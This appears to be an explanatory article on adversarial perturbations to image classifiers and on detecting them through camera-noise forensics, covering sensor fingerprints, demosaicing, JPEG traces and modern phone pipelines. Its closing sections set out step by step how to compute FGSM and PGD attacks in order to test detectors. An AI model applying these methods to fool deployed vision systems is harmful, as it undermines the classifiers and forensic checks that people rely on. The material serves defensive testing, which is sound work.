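# Adversarial noise in images and how to tell it from camera noise

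## Adversarial noise, camera noise and the detector's decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer while a person still sees the same content. Camera noise is the faint grain that a sensor and its software leave in a photograph. When they are visible at all, the two look much alike. Since 2018 a few researchers have proposed using camera noise to detect adversarial perturbations. Their detector, a camera-consistency test, rejects an image whose camera traces are missing, damaged or improbable. How well this test can work depends partly on physics and partly on who sends the images.

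### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Most files store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Two smaller collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, are also very common in this literature. Each MNIST image is a greyscale handwritten digit with 784 numbers, and each CIFAR-10 image is a small colour picture with 3,072.

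An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. Current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the network first computes a raw score for every class *i*, the logit $Z(x)_i$. A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

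$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. If an image of a cat gets logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "ostrich", softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the answer is "cat". An attacker who raises the dog logit by slightly more than 1, without changing the others, changes the answer to "dog".

Finding that push requires a gradient. Developers train a network with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for an image whose label they know. The gradient of the loss is its rate of change with respect to each number it depends on. In training, those numbers are the network's parameters, and the developer adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can hold the parameters fixed and treat the pixels as the variables, which gives one value for each colour of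 each pixel. A positive value means that brightening the pixel slightly in that colour would raise the loss, and a negative value means that darkening it would. The size of the value gives the strength of the effect.

The attacker still has to keep the change small. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, commonly 8 out of 255 levels. This is a limit on the L∞ norm, or max norm, of the change. Carlini and Wagner also list L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0, the number of altered pixels. The aim is that a viewer notices no difference, which all three norms measure only indirectly.

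### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that imperceptible changes to an image could change the label a network gives it. They framed the attack as an optimisation problem, seeking the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label *l* to *x* + *r*, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

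"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial versions of every sample tried, in all the networks studied. In one test AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a column of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than two levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

A comparison with random noise shows that the size of adversarial noise explains very little of the damage it does. One small MNIST network made no errors on its training images, but adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. At 0.3, about five times the strength of the perturbations, it caused a 5% error rate.

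What does explain it, according to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is how the changes line up with the classifier. Take a purely linear model, which multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change η to the image *x*, the score becomes

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

The attacker sets every element of η to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding weight. Every element then pushes the score in the same direction, and the score moves by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average magnitude of a weight. The contributions of random noise mostly cancel, and the expected shift is zero. If the weights are all about equal in size, noise with random signs typically moves the score by about ε*m*√*n*. For an ImageNet-sized input, the attacker's change is then about 390 times as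 effective as random noise of the same magnitude. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. They showed that a one-step version of the attack changed the label GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on one model can cause errors in a different model, an effect called transfer. Perturbations computed for one MNIST network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a second network with a different layout, trained on the same images, and 5.9% in a third network trained on entirely separate images. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%.

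Transfer matters because attackers differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or has to use a substitute model and hope the attack transfers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its terminology for attacks on machine learning, and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Usage is loose, though. Carlini and Wagner's black-box attacker knows which detector is in place and how its owner trained it, which NIST would probably count as gray-box. They also describe an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know there is a detector. A detection result against an oblivious attacker is much weaker evidence than one against an adaptive attack,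 in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector.

### Noise with a different cause

An attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel value based on a classifier's weights. Camera noise comes from the hardware and does not depend on those weights. Part of it is a fixed pattern called the sensor fingerprint, or PRNU (photo-response non-uniformity). *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) attributes this pattern to manufacturing imperfections and describes it as unique to one sensor and stable over a device's lifetime. Forensic examiners already use the fingerprint to link photographs to cameras, and they use breaks in it to find edited regions. The second use relies on the general principle, stated in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection*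 (2025), that manipulation often disrupts the statistical or physical patterns of real images. An adversarial perturbation is also a manipulation, but it consists of small changes spread over the whole image.

Nixon, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *SPN dash*, applied this reasoning in a detector for mobile devices that checks the integrity of the sensor noise in a submitted image. They reported up to 94% accuracy in detecting added adversarial noise at 256 by 256 pixels, with some tolerance of rescaling and light compression. They also reported that it needed a tenth of the computation of detectors based on neural networks.

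The proposal works only if perturbations measurably disturb camera traces and legitimate inputs come from cameras.

There is a decent argument that adversarial noise causes a measurable disturbance. *ForensicsSAM* (2025), which presents a system for finding forged images, argues that because adversarial noise is crafted to mislead a model, it tends to contain structured artefacts that depart from natural image statistics, and it trains a small network to spot them. But a different cause does not guarantee different statistics. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors, each built on some supposed difference between valid and adversarial images, and defeated every one with attacks aimed at that detector. None of the ten looked for a sensor fingerprint, so the result does not settle the camera case, but it should lower confidence that a difference seen in today's attacks will remain when an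 attacker tries to remove it. A perturbation also adds to the camera's noise without erasing it, so the test has to detect a small addition to a fingerprint that is itself faint.

The assumption about cameras is simpler but fails more easily. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) relies on the fact that AI-generated images lack the sensor noise of real photographs. This helps identify generated images, but missing camera traces are an unreliable sign of a perturbation because harmless generated pictures and drawings lack them too.

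### The decision and its errors

Whatever it measures, the detector ends with a choice between accepting an image and rejecting it.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless image** | Correct acceptance: the classifier labels the image as usual | False alarm: an honest user or process loses a valid input |
| **Perturbed image** | Miss: the classifier receives the attacker's input | Detection: the attack stops here |

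Two rates summarise the table, one for each row:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless images rejected}}{\text{all harmless images}}, \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{perturbed images rejected}}{\text{all perturbed images}}$$

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so neither means much without the other. A detector that rejects every image has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%. Carlini and Wagner suggest that a working system would probably need a false-alarm rate well below 1%. At 1%, a service that receives a million harmless photographs a day would reject 10,000 of them.

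A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a detector's errors divide between false alarms and missed perturbed images, a difference that matters to its operator. On an even mixture of harmless and perturbed images, a detector with 94% accuracy could have a 6% false-alarm rate and a 94% detection rate, no false alarms and 88% detection, or 12% false alarms and perfect detection.

A classifier can still be wrong about an image that the detector accepts. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI* (2019) describes a collection of unaltered photographs, compiled by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, that common classifiers mislabel, mistaking a squirrel for a sea lion and a dragonfly for a manhole cover. A camera-consistency test should accept these photographs because they came from real cameras.

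### Detection, purification and resistance

Detection is only one way to deal with a perturbed image. *Spiking Neural Network* (2025), a paper on authenticating radio transmitters, describes alternatives that also exist for images. One is purification, which tries to remove the perturbation, for instance by having a second network reconstruct the input, and then passes the result to the classifier. Purification doesn't reject any inputs, but it alters harmless ones too, and if it smooths away fine detail, it may well remove the camera traces. A system that uses both purification and a camera test should run the camera test first.

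A resistant classifier gives the right label with the perturbation still in place. Developers usually build one through adversarial training, computing perturbations during training and teaching the model the correct labels for the perturbed images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the goal as correctly classifying every point in a small ball around each image, whereas ordinary training covers only the image itself. In an early result on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut one network's error rate on their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

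*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed that detection is in one important sense no easier than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. The paper treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject images. The detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error. A perturbed image that is accepted and labelled correctly does not count as a failure here, though the table above counts it as a miss.

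From any such detector one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Take an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the clean original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where the detector's guarantee holds, so the label is right. The search is impractical on a large network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that data limits robustness more than computing power does. A claim of robust detection at 8/255 is therefore about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at 4/255, where the best CIFAR-10 models he cites reached roughly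 79% robust accuracy. He checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art.

Tramèr's proof applies to camera-based detectors, as to any others, when the claim covers every perturbation within the budget. Nixon and colleagues' 94% is a much more modest claim, limited to the adversarial noise in their experiments, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof would apply if the figure were read as protection against all small perturbations.

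### Three settings

How much any of this matters depends on where the images come from and what a rejection costs.

The operator of a fixed industrial camera that photographs parts on a production line can take as many reference pictures as the fingerprint estimate requires. The standard forensic procedure suits this case well. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes it as measuring how strongly images from the right camera and from other cameras correlate with the reference pattern, then choosing a threshold that balances false acceptance against false rejection. Every legitimate input comes from a known camera, and a false alarm may require no more than a second exposure. The attacker has to get between the sensor and the classifier or put something in front of the lens.

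A photo-upload service has none of that control. Its users own thousands of different phones, and many of the pictures have already passed through other software. Camera traces are very sensitive to changes in resolution and to repeated compression, and *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) notes that both are very common on social media. Some photographs without adversarial noise will therefore arrive with damaged traces, and each false alarm affects a customer. A yes-or-no answer is too crude for this setting. *Fast Confidence Detection* (2019), another detector based on sensor noise, outputs the probability that an image is adversarial, so the system's response can depend on the score. The service might ask for the original file when the score is middling, and send only the highest-scoring images to a human reviewer.

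Some sites accept any image, including photographs, paintings, screenshots, renders and generated pictures. Honest uploads to these sites often lack camera traces, so an operator who rejects images without them would also block legitimate drawings.

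## What a camera leaves in a photograph

A digital camera turns light into electric charge, the charge into numbers, and the numbers into a finished picture. The last stage, called the camera pipeline, includes demosaicing, denoising, colour and tone correction, and compression. The sensor and the pipeline both leave camera traces, but later steps often weaken the traces of earlier ones, so a detector can use only the traces that remain in the file.

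### From photons to numbers

Each pixel of a sensor is a patch of silicon a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and they build up during the exposure. The camera then moves the charge off the sensor, amplifies it and converts it to a number. The ISO setting controls the amplification.

Photons arrive at random, so even under steady light a pixel collects a slightly different number of electrons in each exposure. This variation is called photon shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects *N* electrons on average has shot noise of √*N* electrons. The signal-to-noise ratio is also √*N*, as *Poisson Noise Reduction with Higher-order Natural Image Prior Model* (2016) points out. Bright areas therefore have more noise than dark ones, but less in proportion to their brightness.

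The electronics that read out the charge add their own error, called read noise. It is about the same size at every brightness and roughly follows a bell curve. According to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024), shot noise and read noise are the main sources of noise in a sensor.

Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, even in complete darkness, and these electrons form the dark current. Fridrich explains in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic* that the dark current grows with temperature and exposure time. It is usually very weak at exposures of 1/60 of a second or shorter, but it can dominate a long exposure of a dark scene. A pixel with an extreme dark current is called a "hot pixel" and appears as a bright dot in the same place across photographs.

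For a pixel whose noise-free value is *x*, shot noise and read noise together give the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(I \mid x) = a\,x + b$$

where *ax* is the shot noise and *b* the read noise. Both parameters depend on the sensor and the ISO setting, and *RPG-VST* (2026) gives each colour of filter on the sensor its own pair. Someone who has the camera can measure them by photographing evenly lit surfaces at several brightnesses, plotting the variance against the mean, and fitting a straight line. The model fails at the ends of the range, because no value can fall below black or rise above white. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) shows the effect for a Nexus 6P phone at ISO 6400, where the average of many noisy readings strays well away from the true brightness near both limits.

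### The sensor fingerprint

Fridrich traces the fixed pattern of the sensor fingerprint to small differences in the size of the pixels and to unevenness in the silicon, which make some pixels convert slightly more light into charge than their neighbours do. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, write the standard model as

$$I = I_0 + I_0 K + \Theta$$

Here *I*₀ is the image that a perfect sensor would record, *K* is the fingerprint, with one small number for each pixel, and Θ is all the other noise, most of it random. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. A pixel with *K* = 0.005 reads half a percent too high, which is one level at a brightness of 200, a tenth of a level at 20, and nothing in pure black.

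The term *I*₀*K* is weak even in good light. Fridrich gives its typical average energy as 0.5 in an even grey image at level 128, which corresponds to about 0.7 grey levels. The term is still useful because it appears in every picture that isn't completely dark and survives lossy compression and many other kinds of processing.

To see something this faint, analysts subtract a denoised version of an image from the original and study what remains, called the noise residual. *K* stays the same from photograph to photograph while the scene and the random noise change, so analysts can estimate *K* by combining the residuals of a few dozen pictures. No denoiser separates noise from content perfectly, so the residual also contains traces of the scene, especially around edges and in textured areas.

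A photograph also contains traces of the lens. *An Analysis of Optical Contributions to a Photo-Sensor's Ballistic Fingerprints* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the lenses from small Sony sensors and compared pictures taken through a lens with pictures taken through a pinhole. They attributed nearly 75% of the power of the repeatable pattern to the fingerprint itself, 23% to the lens and 2.5% to dark current. Only three sensors, all of one type, still worked after their lenses were removed, so the exact shares may differ for other cameras. Still, the operator of a production-line camera would be wise to take new reference pictures after changing the lens.

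### How large the noise is

A worked example shows how camera noise compares with a perturbation of 8 levels. Assume that pixel values are linear, meaning proportional to the light, and take a pixel at mid-grey, level 127.5 of 255. If it has collected *N* electrons, each electron is worth 127.5/*N* levels, and the shot noise in levels is

$$\frac{127.5}{N}\sqrt{N} = \frac{127.5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In good light the pixel might collect 5,000 electrons, which gives shot noise of about 1.8 levels. In poor light it might collect only 300, and the camera amplifies them about 17 times as much to reach the same grey. The shot noise is then about 7.4 levels.

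The parameter *a* in the variance model is the number of levels per electron, 0.0255 in the first case and 0.425 in the second. Read noise hardly matters at this brightness. Read noise of 3 electrons would raise the total noise in poor light from 7.4 to about 7.5 levels, and would exceed the shot noise only in pixels that collect fewer than 9 electrons.

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. A budget of 8 levels is more than four times the camera noise in good light and about the same as the camera noise in poor light. The variances of independent noise sources add, so a perturbed photograph taken in good light has total noise of √(1.8² + 8²), or about 8.2 levels. An unperturbed photograph would have the same noise at mid-grey if each pixel collected about 240 electrons. A detector that measures only the amount of noise therefore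 can't distinguish a perturbed daylight photograph from an ordinary one taken at dusk.

The ISO value in a file's metadata can help tell camera noise from adversarial noise, but an attacker can edit it, and social networks routinely delete metadata on upload (Verdoliva, 2020, *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*).

### Demosaicing and periodic correlation

A sensor pixel measures only the amount of light, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters that lets each pixel record one colour. The common Bayer pattern repeats a square of four pixels with one red filter, two green and one blue. A finished picture needs three values for each pixel, or twelve for the square, but the sensor records only four. Demosaicing computes the other eight from nearby pixels.

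In the simplest method, the software fills in a missing green value by averaging the four recorded green values around it. Averaging four independent errors halves their size, so in an even grey area the computed greens have half the noise of the recorded ones. The noise in each computed value also has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each of the four values used to compute it. The recorded and computed greens alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the pattern in the noise repeats every two pixels.

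Real cameras use more elaborate methods whose details vary by model, but Verdoliva describes a subtle periodic correlation as a general result of demosaicing. This correlation produces strong peaks in the Fourier spectrum, which breaks an image down into repeating patterns of different spacing. Popescu and Farid built one of the first forensic tests on it in 2005, and other researchers have used the peaks to distinguish photographs from computer graphics.

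### From raw values to a finished file

Colour correction then adjusts for the different sensitivities of the red, green and blue pixels, usually by making each output colour a weighted sum of all three recorded colours. An error in one recorded colour therefore appears in all three output colours, so their noise is correlated.

Denoising removes much of the random noise, mostly in smooth areas, where software can average neighbouring pixels without blurring an edge. Sharpening then amplifies fine detail, including any fine noise that remains. Together, these steps change the noise's spatial spectrum, meaning how its strength is divided between fine grain and coarser blotches.

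The tone curve converts linear values into values that suit a screen, brightening the shadows more than the highlights. An ordinary tone curve can also remove most of shot noise's dependence on brightness, which is its most basic property. Suppose the curve is a square root, which is close to the standard curves for screens. The curve multiplies a small error in an input value *x* by the slope at that point, which is proportional to 1/√*x*. Shot noise is proportional to √*x*, so the two effects cancel. In the worked example, the noise in the finished picture would be about 1.3 levels at every brightness in good light and 5.2 in poor light. A detector that relies on noise varying with brightness has to estimate the curve and undo it.

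Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, fitted a statistical model to the noise that remains after processing, using pairs of noisy and clean smartphone pictures. They then removed one component of the model at a time. Removing the correlation between neighbouring pixels raised the model's error in spatial correlation almost sevenfold and its error in colour correlation almost ninefold. Most of the correlation was short-range, and a 5 by 5 pixel filter captured it about as well as a 25 by 25 one.

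Replacing the measured noise at each brightness with a bell curve of the same mean and variance more than doubled the errors in the distribution. The real noise was lopsided and had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. A test that checks only whether the variance follows *ax* + *b* would therefore miss much of the structure in finished pictures. However, the photographs come from a dataset published in 2018, and phones have changed a good deal since.

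The final stage is usually JPEG compression, which divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then quantises the strength of each pattern, dividing it by a step size and rounding the result. With a step of 10, a strength of 43 becomes 4 in the file and 40 when a viewer opens it. After compression, every strength is a multiple of its step, and small jumps at the edges of the blocks form a faint grid that repeats every eight pixels. Verdoliva adds that manufacturers choose their own tables of step sizes, and that even the choice between rounding up, down or to the nearest integer leaves a detectable mark. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) notes that such traces are particularly useful when the metadata is missing.

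An adversarial perturbation disturbs this regularity. In a greyscale image, changing every pixel by plus or minus 8 shifts the 64 strengths in a block by about 8 on average (as a root mean square), so strengths that were multiples of 10 no longer are. These irregular strengths remain if the attacker saves the image without further compression. Saving it as a new JPEG rounds the strengths again, leaving subtler traces of double compression. Those traces are weak grounds for suspicion, because many pictures that nobody has tampered with have also been saved as JPEGs more than once.

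### Properties that might separate the two

The demosaicing example shows how a perturbation could be detectable even if its size is not unusual. The table gives the noise, in levels, of the green values in an even mid-grey area, before and after an attacker adds or subtracts 8 from every value. It assumes linear values, simple averaging, and a perturbation whose signs are independent from pixel to pixel.

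| | 5,000 electrons | 300 electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded values, clean | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Recorded values, perturbed | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Computed values, clean | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Computed values, perturbed | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Correlation of adjacent values, clean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of adjacent values, perturbed | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In the clean picture, recorded values have twice the noise of computed ones in any light. After the attack, they have 2% more noise than computed values in good light and 23% more in poor light. The attack also reduces the correlation between adjacent values, nearly to zero in good light and by almost three quarters in poor light. A detector that measures periodicity could therefore flag the dim photograph, where the amount of noise is little evidence of an attack.

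Colour can also help distinguish the two, because the pipeline mixes the three colour channels in a particular way, and an attacker who computes a separate gradient for each colour has no reason to reproduce that mix. Brightness can help too, if the detector can undo the tone curve. With the example's good-light settings, linear camera noise rises from about 0.5 levels in a dark area at level 10 to 2.5 in a bright one at level 250, while a perturbation of fixed size is equally strong in both. The spatial spectrum of a perturbation is harder to predict. A perturbation made of independent random signs would be equally strong in fine and coarse patterns, unlike camera noise after denoising and compression, but real perturbations follow a classifier's gradients, which may well be correlated between neighbouring pixels.

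The attack dilutes the fingerprint too. At mid-grey in good light, the fingerprint's 0.7 levels account for about 13% of the noise variance before the attack and less than 1% after it. The fingerprint remains, however, so finding the right one in an image doesn't rule out a perturbation.

All of these figures describe a single exposure with very little processing. Few phones still take photographs that way.

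### What phones have changed

A modern phone usually takes several pictures for each press of the shutter button, then aligns and merges them. *Project Indigo* (Levoy and Kainz, 2025) describes a camera app from Adobe that merges up to 32. Merging divides random noise by the square root of the number of frames, so nine frames cut it to a third. In the poor-light example, merging 32 frames would reduce the noise at mid-grey from 7.4 levels to about 1.3, less than a single exposure has in good light. This makes a perturbation of 8 levels easier to notice, but it also breaks the link between light and noise that the variance model depends on. The model's parameters now vary with the number of frames. *Sensor Fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2022) describes merged high-dynamic-range (HDR) images as a mixture whose weights depend on the content, so the parameters can also vary within one picture.

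Local tone mapping brightens some regions and darkens others so that a high-contrast scene fits on a screen. Levoy and Kainz show a photograph of two people in front of a window in which the highlights on a man's jeans end up as bright as the sunlit grass outside, although the grass gave the sensor far more light. Two pixels can thus have the same value in the file but quite different noise, so no single curve of noise against brightness can describe the whole photograph.

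Merging also moves the fingerprint. The hand shakes between frames, so the phone shifts them into line before adding them, and a single point in the picture then combines readings from different sensor pixels. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) measured these shifts in a Samsung HDR photograph. In the top-left corner, the noise pattern was off by 5 pixels in one direction and 3 in the other, and in the bottom-left by 5 and −3. A test that relies on *K* lining up with the whole frame will find a weak match or none, even if nobody has tampered with the picture.

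The shifts were visible only because the phone's software had added a strong pattern. Vázquez-Padín and his co-authors found the same repeating diagonal pattern in photographs from the versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ sold outside the United States. It was stronger than the fingerprint, and it appeared in pictures from both the wide and telephoto cameras of the later phones, even though the two cameras have different sensors. Its exact origin is unclear. The pattern seems to be absent from newer Galaxy S models, but the mid-range A56, released in 2025, still has one of this kind.

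Apple's portrait mode adds noise on purpose. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, describe how it works:

1. The phone takes an ordinary photograph and estimates the distance of each part of the scene.
2. It blurs the background to imitate a large lens, which also removes the natural noise there.
3. It adds synthetic noise to the blurred regions so that they match the rest, scaling a stored pattern by the ISO setting and the local brightness.

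The stored pattern is fixed for a given iPhone and software version. An untampered portrait therefore has sensor noise on the face and computed noise behind it, where the fingerprint is unreliable. A detector that treats computed noise as evidence of an attack would wrongly flag such pictures.

Levoy and Kainz mention that most phone camera apps use neural networks to recognise parts of a scene, then smooth skin and make skies bluer. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) reports wider concern among forensic researchers that AI-based imaging in phones undermines identifying a camera by its sensor noise. When a network also does the denoising, what it removes can depend on what it recognises in the scene, so the remaining noise may differ between a face and a wall of the same brightness. Neither *ax* + *b* nor a fixed correlation between neighbouring pixels allows for such a difference.

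Even so, these pipelines seem to hide the fingerprint without destroying it. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) studied 30 recent phones, including the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the Pixel 10 Pro and the Galaxy S25 Ultra. They found that phones of the same model share a component that makes their fingerprints look alike. For iPhones on one software version, at a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong phones, the usual matching score was high enough to accept the right phone in only 11.2% of comparisons. Subtracting the average score of the other phones of that model raised this to 93.8%. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the study had at most six phones for each combination of model and software, and the method assumes that the right phone is among the candidates.

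Their data also give an idea of how many kinds of normal picture a detector would have to learn. The 37,765 pictures they started from came from just four phone models but fell into 125 combinations of resolution and metadata. Some of these combinations may share the same processing, but software versions and shooting modes clearly matter.

Someone who controls the camera can avoid part of the problem by saving raw files, which hold the sensor's values before most of the processing. In the Samsung study, raw files from a Galaxy S10 lacked the diagonal pattern, and the fingerprint taken from them produced no false matches at the standard threshold. But a raw file can still combine several exposures, as do those saved by Levoy and Kainz's app, which merges the burst before saving.

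## Making test attacks with gradients

The attack in the demosaicing example adds or subtracts 8 levels everywhere, with signs that look random. Some attacks do roughly that, but others change a few per cent of the values by a single level. A detector that catches the first kind may miss the second altogether, so a tester has to run several attacks. The usual minimum is three white-box methods: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

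### Aligned noise and random noise

All three work by lining up the noise with the classifier, and putting numbers into the linear model described earlier shows how much that matters. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, noise whose signs match the weights moves the score by

$$\varepsilon m n = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47$$

Noise of the same size with random signs typically moves it by

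$$\varepsilon m \sqrt{n} = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 388 \approx 0.12$$

Suppose the score is the dog logit minus the cat logit, and that it starts at −1. Aligned noise raises the score to 46, which changes the label from cat to dog. Random-sign noise would need to shift the score by eight times its typical amount to change the label, which practically never happens by chance. Camera noise moves the score even less, by about 0.03 in good light (1.8 levels of noise) and about 0.11 in poor light (7.4 levels). Correlation between neighbouring pixels changes these numbers a little, but the grain is still unrelated to the classifier's weights.

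Experiments on real networks support this. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, drew up to 700,000 random perturbations for each image and counted the image as misclassified if even one of them changed the label. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, still failed on far fewer images than it did under attack, except when large perturbations were allowed. But noise that is only slightly aligned with an attack can still do harm. When Rossolini added mostly random noise that averaged about 1.3 levels and had a correlation of about 0.05 with the direction of a one-step attack, ResNet-50 mislabelled 20% of the images on average.

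The linear model is a simplification, and researchers disagree about how good it is. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided a network's output along lines from an image into straight pieces. It found more pieces in the attack direction than in a random one, and takes this as refuting the linear explanation. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the target class's logit from 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to their adversarial versions and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be right, since many short pieces with similar slopes make a nearly straight line.

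Random noise makes a good control because it is harmless. A tester can add random changes of ±8 levels to a separate set of photographs and run the detector on those too. If the detector rejects them as often as it rejects attacks, it is detecting added noise in general and will probably also reject unaltered photographs that are noisy.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It needs a single gradient calculation:

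$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *J* is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, *y* is the correct label, and "sign" keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative for each pixel value. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The noise changes nearly every pixel value by the full amount the budget allows. The exceptions are values whose gradient is exactly zero and values so close to black or white that the full change would push them outside the valid range.

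FGSM works well against ordinary classifiers when any wrong label will do. In Rossolini's tests on ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-50 on 92.9% of images at a budget of 4 levels. Doubling the budget reduced that slightly, to 90.9%, and the rate also fell for two of the other three models. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a long step can overshoot. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also notes that a step of fixed size leaves most of the allowed region unexplored. When Carlini and Wagner required a specific label chosen at random, FGSM succeeded on only 2% of ImageNet images.

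FGSM is easy for a camera-consistency test to detect, as the good-light figures in the demosaicing example suggest. A detector that misses it is probably broken, but FGSM is the mildest of the three tests, so a detector that catches it may still fail the other two.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

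$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where *L* is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. In practice:

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
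3. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and within 0 to 255.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 8, a value that started at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the next gradient step would add 2, the projection sets it to 108.

The repeated correction makes the attack much more effective. With 20 steps and a budget of 4 levels, PGD fooled all four of Rossolini's models on at least 99.7% of images. FGSM fooled one of them, the vision transformer ViT-B, on only 64.5%.

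PGD noise is dense too, but it may not change every value by the full budget, because a value can move up in one step and down in the next. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) gives the total size of the changes that several attacks made to ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16 levels. If the pictures were the usual 224 by 224 pixels, ten steps of PGD changed each value by 8.0 levels on average, compared with 15.5 for FGSM. A variant with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step, averaged 10.4.

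If the same proportions hold at a budget of 8, PGD noise has a root-mean-square size of about 4.7 levels. In the demosaicing example, that would cut the correlation between adjacent green values from 0.5 to about 0.03 in good light and 0.26 in poor light. An attack at the full 8 levels cut it to 0.01 and 0.14. The detector would therefore still have a strong signal in good light, but a noticeably weaker one in poor light.

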